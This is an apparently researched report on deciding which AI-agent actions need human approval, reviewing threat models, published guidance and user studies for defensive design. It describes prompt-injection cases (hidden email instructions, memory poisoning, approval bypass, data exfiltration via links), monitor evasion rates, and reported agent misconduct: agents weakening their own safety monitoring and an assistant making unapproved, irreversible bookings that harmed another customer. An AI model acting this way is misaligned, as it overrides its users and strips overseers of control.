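P is the threat's likelihood, I is its impact, and E is its exploitability, or how easily an attacker could carry it out. Each is rated 1, 2 or 3. The ten scores range from 9 to 27, and the paper again gives no threshold for approval. In its illustrations, a score of 8 is moderate and a score of 9 is high priority, so all ten threats would be high priority. Nine of the ten have the maximum impact rating, so impact does little to distinguish them.

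The ranking is also a poor guide to where approval would help. Resource exhaustion, in which an attacker floods the agent with data, has the top score of 27. When Zambare and colleagues replayed attack traffic at 10,000 packets per second, updates that normally took seven or eight seconds took more than 13. Approval could not have prevented the delay, because the agent was not taking any unusual action that a person could refuse.

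By contrast, misuse of the agent's tools scores 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. The example for this threat is a forged trigger that leads to a malicious firewall update, and a person could reasonably approve or refuse a firewall change. A team working down the list would reach this threat fifth. If the company required approval for scores of 18 or more, the firewall change would not need it. Raising the likelihood from medium to high would make the score 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, and the change would then need approval.

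One of the paper's tests suggests an even larger shift. Zambare and colleagues rate the poisoning of the agent's stored knowledge at 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 because of low exploitability. In the test, they added 20 false attack records to the agent's history file. The agent then recorded network traffic for much longer than necessary, which slowed its detection of real attacks. They describe this attack as low-effort. If so, exploitability should be 3 and the score 27, equal to the highest on the list. They may have rated exploitability low because a real attacker, unlike the testers, would first have to get access to the file.

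The ratings are still useful because they make a team write down its assumptions, which others can later challenge. A team can test a decision by moving each estimate one step up and down to see whether the outcome changes. If the need for approval depends on a disputed likelihood, impact and reversibility are a better basis for deciding. Likelihood is the hardest of the three to know in advance, and a low likelihood doesn't make a bank transfer to a stranger any easier to recover.

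### Confirmation at memory writes and high-impact actions

Brodt and colleagues consider where a safeguard could interrupt an attack, so they do not need to estimate likelihood. In the promptware kill chain, they place user confirmation before an application writes to its long-term memory and before it carries out a high-impact action.

Their account of how attacks enter explains why they do not require human approval at that point. Sometimes the user is the attacker and would simply approve. In other cases the agent collects the hostile content itself while doing ordinary work, such as summarising the day's email. The instructions may be hidden in characters that the model reads but the application does not display, or in text the same colour as the background, so the person would be approving what looks like a normal message. Approval at entry would also have to cover every email and web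 page, which would leave little for the agent to do alone. Entry also does no damage by itself, since the attacker still needs the model to act.

Approving a memory write is a smaller and clearer decision for the person. The application can show the sentence it is about to save, and the person can ask why a supplier's quotation should change how the agent treats future invoices. Confirmation does not help with instructions that stay in old emails or calendar entries, because the agent does not write them to memory.

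Of the 17 listed attacks that kept a foothold, only six did so in a way that requiring confirmation of memory writes addresses. Requiring confirmation of the final action is relevant to far more cases, because every attack has a final action.

The researchers rate user confirmation and other safeguards by their costs. The table shows five of them.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | Burden on users | Effort to introduce | Effort to maintain |
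|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for hostile instructions | Mainly entry | Low | Low | High |
| User confirmation | Memory writes and high-impact actions | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Regular resets of memory | Persistence | High | High | Low |
| Automatic checks of an action against authorised goals | Final action | Low | Medium | Low |
| Isolated environments for actions | Final action | High | High | Low |

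These ratings are based on definitions, not measurements. A medium burden, for example, means that a safeguard adds steps or delays but leaves the system's functions intact, so five confirmations a day would get the same rating as 500. The low rating for maintenance seems too low. The paper rates maintenance as medium if somebody has to update the safeguard when the system gains new features, and a new tool may well bring a high-impact action that somebody has to add to the list.

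Brodt and colleagues accept that confirmation reduces the risk without removing it, because people make mistakes. In one demonstration they cite, hidden instructions led GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to insert a secret weakness that human code reviewers missed. They list "approval bypass" as the method of privilege escalation in an attack on Cursor, another coding assistant. A confirmation step therefore needs protection from the agent whose actions it controls.

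The value of user confirmation also depends on which user the system asks. In Chu's help-desk example, the customer was the attacker, so the system should have asked an employee to confirm the saved instruction.

This route gives reasons for where to require approval, because the two approval points follow from how the attacks work. It is less complete about which actions to include. Every memory write qualifies, but the paper doesn't define "high-impact", so the team must go back to rating its actions at the final stage.

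### The lethal trifecta

A different approach starts from what an agent can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it away. If any one is missing, the theft cannot be completed.

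Willison's argument works without an estimate of likelihood because he assumes that some attack will eventually succeed. Attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways and try again after each failure, so he regards a filter that stops 95% of attacks as inadequate. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely, and does not conclude that a person should approve the agent's actions. Companies whose products had this weakness usually fixed it by closing the channel through which the data left.

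It can be hard to tell which actions send data outside the system. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes two cases from 2026. In the first, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. This looks harmless, but the emails could contain images stored on outside servers, so opening one could send data to an attacker. In the second, a researcher used a website to get Anthropic's Claude to spell out private details by following links one letter at a time. The site obtained the user's name, home city and employer, although each step looked like ordinary reading. A company that required approval only for outgoing messages would have missed both.

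### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this reasoning into a rule that can lead to human approval. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in the same session, the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum it needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable form of validation.

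Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant that could be tricked into forwarding its user's inbox. The developer could remove A by limiting the assistant to messages from trusted senders, B by keeping it away from private data, or C by having a person check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. Two other examples are also hypothetical. A travel assistant reads the web and holds personal information, so it has to ask before it makes any booking or payment. A coding agent works largely without approval because it accepts data only from known authors.

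Meta comes closest of these sources to deriving the requirement from a system's design. Under its rule, an agent with all three properties needs supervision, and the team doesn't have to calculate a score. The limit of two is still a rule of thumb, which Meta based partly on Willison's trifecta and partly on a similar policy for the Chromium browser. The rule also applies to the whole agent, so the team still has to work out which actions a person should see. In the travel example, these are the actions under C.

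The rule depends on the premise that developers cannot yet reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) supports this with an October 2025 test in which researchers adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of the defences reported almost no successful attacks. Willison also welcomed the inclusion of changes in C, because his own trifecta covers only data theft.

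However, posting as simonw (2025), Willison soon objected that Meta's diagram marks A (untrusted input) and C (the power to change things) together as safe, although the pair can do harm without any private data. In the purchasing system, an agent that reads suppliers' websites and updates delivery dates might hold no private data, but a false page could still make it postpone an urgent order. Willison admitted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

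The rule is also difficult to apply to multi-agent systems, because Meta states it for one agent in one session. In the purchasing system, an agent that reads websites and updates supplier records has A and C, while the ordering agent has B and C. Each stays within the limit, but together they have all three properties. The team therefore has to treat any record whose contents came from a website as untrusted input, which means the ordering agent has all three properties by itself. Starting a new session may not remove untrusted input, because an instruction saved in long-term memory can carry over.

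Even when an agent has all three properties, the rule does not always require human approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated checking the default on most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. Willison reports that 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among their normal permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The automated mode would have blocked 89% of these actions. In a separate evaluation, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in that mode.

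Automated checks therefore seem better for validating routine coding commands. Willison agrees, but notes that 11% of the dangerous actions would still have gone through. He also doubts that any such check could recognise a malicious package presented as a normal part of testing a program. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do serious harm. The comparison may not apply to payments, which are less frequent and which an accountant can check against an order.

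### Approval when nobody is attacking

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described the incident as an example of an agent achieving its goal in a way the user did not intend. The Directorate recommends that a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions, especially where agents deal with other people or outside services.

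Nobody had attacked the assistant, so a method based on attack stages would have had no attack to trace. The Rule of Two could also have allowed the action, because an assistant that takes instructions only from its user can access an account and change bookings without breaking the rule. Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes.

A rating by impact alone might also have missed the action, because a place on a waiting list is worth little money. The action stands out on reversibility, and because the loss fell on someone who had never agreed to use the assistant. A user who rated only the possible harm to themselves would have overlooked that loss.

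Approval would have helped only if the assistant had needed it for any change to another person's booking. If the assistant had asked only whether to book the class, the user would probably have said yes without learning about the other customer. The gym's software could also have refused the change, which would have protected the other customer from every assistant.

The table applies the three routes to the purchasing system. "Control" in the last column means human approval or another reliable safeguard.

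| Action | Impact and reversibility | Attack stage | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an unfamiliar supplier's website | No approval | No approval | Control if the agent also holds confidential data, since a web request can carry data out |
| Save a supplier's new bank account number | Perhaps none, since staff can correct the record before a payment | Approval, if the record serves as long-term memory | Control if the number came from outside and the agent has access to sensitive systems |
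| Make a large payment to that account | Approval | Approval | Control if the account number came from outside |
| Cancel a colleague's order by mistake, with no outside content involved | Approval if the supplier cannot restore the order | Approval only if the team counts it as high-impact | None |

The routes differ most clearly on the bank account number. The ordering agent pays whichever account the record shows, so the team should either require human approval for that number or have the payment software check it independently.

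## Which actions published guidance and law reserve for a person

A company can compare its own list of actions that need approval with what governments and security organisations have published, most of which is advice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it mainly requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems. Its only rule on confirmation before an action concerns biometric identification, and no part of the article applies until December 2027.

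### The joint guidance's approval rules

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give three examples of actions where a mistake would be serious enough to need a person's review or approval: resetting a system, sending data out of the network ("network egress") and deleting critical records. They also say the system should hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it.

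The rule on logs would have helped in the agencies' hypothetical case, in which an update agent deleted firewall logs at an employee's request. A reviewer could have asked what the deletion had to do with a security patch, but only if the system had sent the request to someone other than the employee who made it.

Network egress is the hardest example to apply. Taken literally, it includes every visit the purchasing system's quotation agent makes to a supplier's website, because opening a page sends a request out of the network. Nobody could approve all of these, but the company could require approval only the first time an agent contacts an outside address. Staff could keep up with those requests, although an attacker might still send data through an address already approved.

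The agencies' examples do not include payments, although their procurement scenario ends with fraudulent payments. Payments may still fall under the agencies' general rule against agents taking high-impact actions without approval, so a team should not treat the examples as a complete list.

A company could easily break the agencies' rule that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is needed. If the prompt tells the purchasing agent to ask before making "important" payments, the model decides which payments are important. Setting a limit in the payment software would keep that decision with the company.

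The agencies' main advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, with controls that stop them from moving on to riskier activities by themselves, and these rules do not give companies permission to use agents for dangerous work. Read strictly, the advice means the purchasing agent should not handle large payments at all, even with approval.

### Agreement among agents, and a person's approval as well

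In the agencies' two tiers, moderate-stakes actions call for agreement among several agents, and high-stakes actions also call for a person's approval. The agencies do not describe a lower tier, but presumably a single agent could carry out low-stakes actions alone.

In the purchasing system, the ordering agent might propose moving a delivery date, and the change would go ahead if the comparison agent and an order-checking agent both agreed. If both agreed to a large payment, the request would then go to the finance manager, who could still refuse it.

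Agreement among agents takes no staff time and could catch simple mistakes, but the agencies do not specify how many agents should take part, whether they must all agree, or whether they should use different models and sources. The last point matters most because agents that share a false source will probably agree, and in the moderate tier no person would notice the error. At least one agent should therefore check the proposal against something the others have not used, such as the supplier's signed contract.

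A team could easily miss these tiers because the agencies put them in their advice on third-party components rather than their advice on human approval. The same list contains the ban on agents changing their own privileges, which is stricter than requiring approval.

### Singapore's four kinds of checkpoint

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives more examples. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates from January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

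- High-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that could make the organisation liable.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
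- Actions that users choose for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Because irreversible actions are a separate category, even a small payment could need approval. IMDA is less strict elsewhere in the framework, where it describes one arrangement in which an agent requests approval before making a payment and another in which it does so only above a predefined amount. The company has to choose between them.

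Requiring approval for unusual behaviour can catch actions that a list would miss. An order for paper might normally need no approval, but an order for fifty times the usual amount would. This depends on a record of what is normal, which a new system lacks. It would also do little against a false bank account number on an invoice for the usual sum.

IMDA recommends refusing by default any new action that no approval policy covers. This is a useful addition to any list of actions that need approval, because an agent with a new tool may be able to do things that nobody considered when writing the list.

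The framework is voluntary. The digital ministry's launch notice, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance that recommends measures to organisations.

### How three companies apply the idea

IMDA includes case studies that show which actions companies decided need human approval. Dayos, which automates business software, rated each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step, then sorted the requests into three tiers.

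| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts once the user confirms |
| Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Corrections to the links between systems | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it |
| High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes of permission | People only |

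Dayos is stricter than the joint guidance in the upper two tiers. It requires an engineer where the agencies would accept agreement among agents, and it bars agents from the most serious actions.

The lowest tier is less convincing. Dayos considers these actions safe to automate because it can reverse them, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. But an attacker could pose as an employee, request a password reset, and then confirm it as the user. Dayos could change the password again, but it could not undo what the attacker had read or sent in the meantime. An "access request" in the lowest tier may also be hard to distinguish from a "change of permission" in the highest.

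Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but has to ask before it edits them, runs a command or contacts a website. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. The assistant can ask again if a suspicious variation of an approved command appears. Permanent approval is convenient for harmless commands, but if someone permanently approved a command that releases software, nobody would have to consent to later releases.

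Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, so the director approves the limits each month instead of each payment. This seems reasonable for payroll, where most payments are predictable. It would suit the purchasing system less well, because a false invoice could fit within a monthly limit.

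### Australia's addendum and OWASP's guide

The Australian Government's 2026 addendum on agentic AI supplements a technical standard for government agencies. It separates criteria that agencies "must" meet from those they "should" meet. The compulsory design criteria include setting minimum technical requirements for "kill switches" that shut an agent down and giving agents only the access they need. Agencies must also prevent agents from assigning themselves access in ways that could expose security weaknesses.

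The addendum lists human approval under "should". It recommends "maintaining approvals for agent use of high-impact tools", providing human reviews at each decision point, and building safeguards into the decision logic so that agents cannot bypass approvals.

The wording about tools could mean that an agency approves the payment tool once, when connecting it to the agent, or that a person must approve every payment. The first reading seems more likely because the surrounding points concern choosing tools and limiting which agents can use them. If so, an agency could follow the recommendation without anyone seeing a particular payment before the agent makes it. An agency that wants a person to approve each payment should write that into its own rules.

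Even the "must" criteria are a government standard for agencies, not legislation. A private company can use them as a model, but the addendum binds it only if a government contract requires the company to meet them.

OWASP's guide for builders is also voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance* reports that the first version, from July 2025, offered technical recommendations to developers and security staff. *Securing Agentic Applications V2* followed in November 2026. OWASP's public description lists secure architectures, identity and access controls, protection while agents are running, supply chain security and testing, for both single agents and multi-agent systems. These subjects are broad, so a team would need the guide itself for advice on particular actions.

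### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use. Article 14 covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of products such as medical devices, while others have uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. An agent that buys office supplies would probably fall outside both groups, even if it made large payments.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

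- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve each action in advance. A recruiter who can understand and overrule an agent's ranking of candidates may provide the required oversight without approving every step. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, goes further by leaving shortlisting and final selection to people. Other laws, such as data protection law, may require more than Article 14 does.

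Article 14 could still lead a provider to require human approval. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation using the system, to carry out. If an agent acts too quickly for anyone to press a stop button in time, a provider might conclude that prior approval is the only effective measure. In a multi-agent system, stopping one agent may also not be enough if others keep acting on its output.

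The article has one much narrower rule, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

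According to Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. The two people who confirm a match may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. They confirm only the identification, not the action that follows. For example, if a camera system matches a visitor to a list of banned people, they check whether it is the same person, but the rule does not require them to agree on whether to turn the visitor away.

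Many companies require two people to approve large payments. That can be a sensible precaution for the purchasing system, but Article 14 does not require it.

### When the law will apply

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed them. The amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, sets two new dates:

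- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems connected with the products covered by Annex I.

Article 14 is in the postponed chapter, so its general oversight duties and its two-person rule do not apply yet. Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

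Companies often replace an agent's model or add tools. If one of these changes is "significant", the agent may lose the exception for existing systems and become subject to Article 14. A company that introduces a recruitment agent in 2026 would be unwise to assume that the exception will still protect it in 2028.

The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The Act names agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that assess such systems, but that list has no rules on human approval.

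### The sources compared by action

In the table, "recommends" means the source advises human approval. "If high-impact" means the source does not name the action, but a general recommendation in it could cover the action.

| Action | Joint guidance | Singapore's framework | Australia's design criteria | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | If high-impact | Recommends | If the tool is high-impact | Silent |
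| Deletion | Recommends for critical records and logs | Recommends if permanent | If the tool is high-impact | Silent |
| Changes of permission | Advises a ban on agents changing their own; others if high-impact | Only if high-stakes; advises an escalation path for extra permissions | Require limits on agents assigning themselves access; approval if the tool is high-impact | Silent |
| Outside communication | Recommends review or approval of network egress | Recommends | If the tool is high-impact | Silent |
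| Code deployment | If high-impact | Only if high-stakes or irreversible | If the tool is high-impact | Silent |
| Memory writes | If high-impact; advises monitoring of memory | Recommends if they edit sensitive data | If the tool is high-impact | Silent |

Every entry in the first three columns is advice except Australia's limit on agents assigning themselves access. That limit is compulsory for government agencies, and it prevents the action instead of requiring a person to approve it.

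The official sources agree most closely on deletion and outside communication, which both the Australian Signals Directorate and IMDA name. Neither includes code deployment in its general list of actions for approval, even though a faulty release can affect every customer at once. One company, Dayos, has chosen to reserve releases for people.

The most serious gap is that none of the four official texts names memory writes as a separate case for approval, although Brodt and colleagues recommend user confirmation for them. IMDA's mention of editing sensitive data would cover a supplier's bank account number if the company classed it as sensitive. It would be less likely to cover a note saying that a supplier's invoices need no order number, although an attacker could use either to obtain a payment.

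### Who has to define "high-impact"

Most of the conditional entries in the table depend on a term that the sources do not fully define. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do not define "high impact", and the Australian Government's design criteria do not define "high-impact tools". IMDA gives examples of "high-stakes" actions but sets no general test. The AI Act defines "high-risk", but that term classifies whole systems and does not help a company decide which of an agent's actions matter most.

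Under the joint guidance, designers or operators set the definition, and these may be different companies. The firm that sells a purchasing agent might require approval only for payments above $10,000, while a $5,000 loss could ruin a small customer. The seller cannot know what each customer can afford to lose, so the customer should set the limit and check that the product can enforce it. The Australian addendum requires each government agency to decide which of its tools are high-impact.

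IMDA suggests that senior leaders set the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the process for escalating decisions, and that product teams turn these into requirements for the agent. For the purchasing system, the finance director could set the payment limit and the product team could build it into the payment software. Users could then ask for stricter limits of their own. Tencent also lets users choose looser settings for low-risk projects, but looser settings are harder to justify when someone else would bear the consequences of a mistake.

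In a multi-agent system, one person or group should define the term for all the agents. The team that maintains supplier records might consider a new bank account number a minor correction, since it can change the number back in seconds. The finance team would see the change as determining where the next payment goes. If each team applied its own definition, the number could reach the ordering agent without anyone's approval.

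## Designing an approval step that people can use well

If the approval request for a supplier's new bank account number reads only "Update supplier record", the finance manager cannot tell this change from a corrected phone number and will probably approve it. The request needs to show the exact action, its target, its effects, and what other agents will do as a result.

| Part of the request | Too little to decide on | Enough to decide on |
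|---|---|---|
| Exact action | "Update record" | Replace the bank account number |
| Target | "Supplier" | The supplier's name, with the old and new numbers side by side |
| Effects | None | The next invoice, for $5,000, goes to the new account, and the bank may be unable to recall it |
| Later steps by other agents | None | The ordering agent will pay on Friday without asking again |

The request should also show where the new number came from, since a number from a signed contract is more trustworthy than one from a web page.

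### Testing what to put in a request

An action can look harmless by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

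Their alternative quotes that instruction, lists the exact tool, file and recipient, and describes the combined effect in one statement: the file contains raw invoice rows, and this action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind the statement. A separate program records these events, because an agent misled by an attacker may also write a misleading request.

Eighty volunteers each tried one of four versions, with 20 people per version. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

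| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

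Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts seemed to help further, by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it may have made no difference. Teams should therefore make sure the facts are on the screen before spending much effort arranging them. However, better requests take about twice as long to read as a short description, and they lead people to refuse slightly more legitimate work.

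The new design did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such violations with the log and 7 of 30 with the new design. This matters for multi-agent systems, where a false claim may pass through several agents before it causes a payment. Hossain and colleagues suggest that such cases may need a small diagram or a step-by-step account.

Their design covers what led up to an action, but they did not test requests that also list what other agents will do next. Those later steps are worth including because most of the harm can come from them, as in the bank account example. If the orchestrator has not yet decided on them, the request should list them as undecided, and any high-impact action that follows should need its own approval.

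### Consent to one action, for a limited time

An approval should cover only the action shown on the screen. If the finance manager approves a new account number, they have not approved a payment, and if the number changes after the approval, the system should ask again. Software can carry out something other than what a person approved, so *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) ties each approval to a particular person, agent, session, tool, set of details, scope and expiry time. Consent also needs to name the action, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) shows. It describes OpenAI's October report that two agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

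Approval should expire because the facts behind it can change. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a new session did not inherit permission to read or delete files in a folder. But a reopened session kept that permission, and they found no way to withdraw it within the app. Someone who allowed deletions in a folder of drafts could therefore reopen the session months later, when the folder held signed contracts, and the agent would still have permission to delete them.

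If nobody answers an approval request, the system should refuse it. The reviewer may be asleep or on holiday, and an attacker could choose such a time. Refusing by default causes delays, so the company needs a second reviewer for urgent requests.

Models seem to respect refusals well. In *DelegationBench* (2026), they acted without a required approval in 2 of 600 cases and took the refused action in none of 268 episodes. With 268 episodes, the true rate of taking refused actions could still be as high as about 1.4%. For payments, it is safer for the payment software to reject anything without a valid approval, so that the outcome does not depend on the model.

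### Four ways an approval step can fail

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe several weaknesses in approval steps, four of which appear in the table. They used generative AI to write a long list of threats and had a specialist review it, so the list is a guide to what could go wrong but not to how often it does.

| Failure | Why several agents make it worse | Safeguard |
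|---|---|---|
| A mild summary hides a risky action | The screen may show one agent's aim but not the payments or database changes that other agents will make | Show the recorded action and mark effects that are serious or hard to undo |
| No single screen shows the whole chain of tools | Each agent's screen lists only its own tools | Put the whole chain in one request, with serious effects visible without opening a further panel |
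| People receive too many requests | One task shared by five agents can produce five requests | Let fixed rules decide clear cases, and ask a person only about the rest |
| A request counts as approved when time runs out | Agents may send requests to different reviewers, each of whom assumes that somebody else will catch a problem | Refuse when time runs out, pass the request to another reviewer, and require two approvers for the most serious actions |

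The safeguards for timeouts are Nguyen and colleagues' own. The others follow from the designs in this section.

Some evidence suggests that poor summaries and excessive requests cause problems in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. The paper concludes that the two problems are connected, because people who receive many requests they cannot interpret eventually allow everything. The reports are not a representative sample, but they show that both failures happen in real use.

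Clearer instructions to agents can remove some unnecessary approval requests. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), researchers replaced the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" with one that limited approval to actions named in the rules or the user's request. Unnecessary requests fell from 278 to 112 in 1,920 episodes, while necessary ones hardly changed (1,030 and 1,015). The vague sentence also made agents more likely to write approval rules that nobody had set into their handoff summaries, which matters where agents pass work to each other. The researchers tested only two fairly small models, but the change is easy enough for any team to try.

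### How often people catch a dangerous request

Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its requests. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates do not prove that users are careless, because most commands in ordinary programming are harmless and an attentive person would approve them too.

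Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence. Only 13.6% of them refused a clearly dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if approval becomes a reflex. Anthropic was testing the case for its own automated alternative, and the testers may have taken less care than an owner would because they were not working on their own projects.

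The widely repeated claim that people miss about a third of risky commands comes from a browser game, which its developer describes in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, they missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that went beyond the agent's job, such as opening a file of passwords. The command they missed most often, in 64.7% of cases, had a familiar name but ran a script that sent data to an outside address, as the agent's history just above the request showed.

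Some players did well by refusing almost everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. The developer acknowledges that the time pressure was artificial and that about 34% of the commands were threats, far more than a programmer would normally see. Because the "one in three" figure comes from a game played under these conditions, it should not be used as an error rate for people at work.

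Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach. When a model reviewed the actions first and referred doubtful ones to a person, the figure was 53.9%.

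A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals were probably real preferences rather than mistakes, since everyone in this group who was asked about phoning the airport agreed to it. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable. The result still suggests that "ask me" is a weak rule for actions a company already knows it wants to forbid.

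The table compares the tests by how common unsafe requests were.

| Test | Unsafe share of requests | Unsafe requests that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding commands | One per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev, browser game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised by effect | 50% | 75.8% |

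People did worst in the only test where danger was rare, which is also the test closest to ordinary work. The tests differ in too many other ways to attribute this to rarity alone, but the higher figures probably overstate how well a finance manager who sees one fraudulent request a year would do.

### Letting software check first

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most approval requests with an automated check. It immediately allows some actions, such as reading files or editing them within the current project, and sends most others to a second model. A fast filter that errs towards blocking examines each action, and a slower check reviews whatever the filter flags. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs, which makes it harder for a misled agent or a hostile web page to manipulate it into approving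 an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to requesting human approval.

In Anthropic's early tests, the complete check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, a rough figure because it represents only about nine misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not cover overwriting the project's history. Automated checks can therefore make much the same mistakes about consent as the agents they supervise.

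Handoffs between agents make consent harder to establish. When an orchestrator gives a task to another agent, its instruction replaces the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the handoff, when it can still refuse. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the result comes back, but then it only adds a warning. The purchasing system could similarly give the payment check both the manager's original request and the orchestrator's version.

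Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, so the controlled test is stronger evidence. In a separate exercise, the checking model missed 7% of synthetic attacks designed to defeat it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

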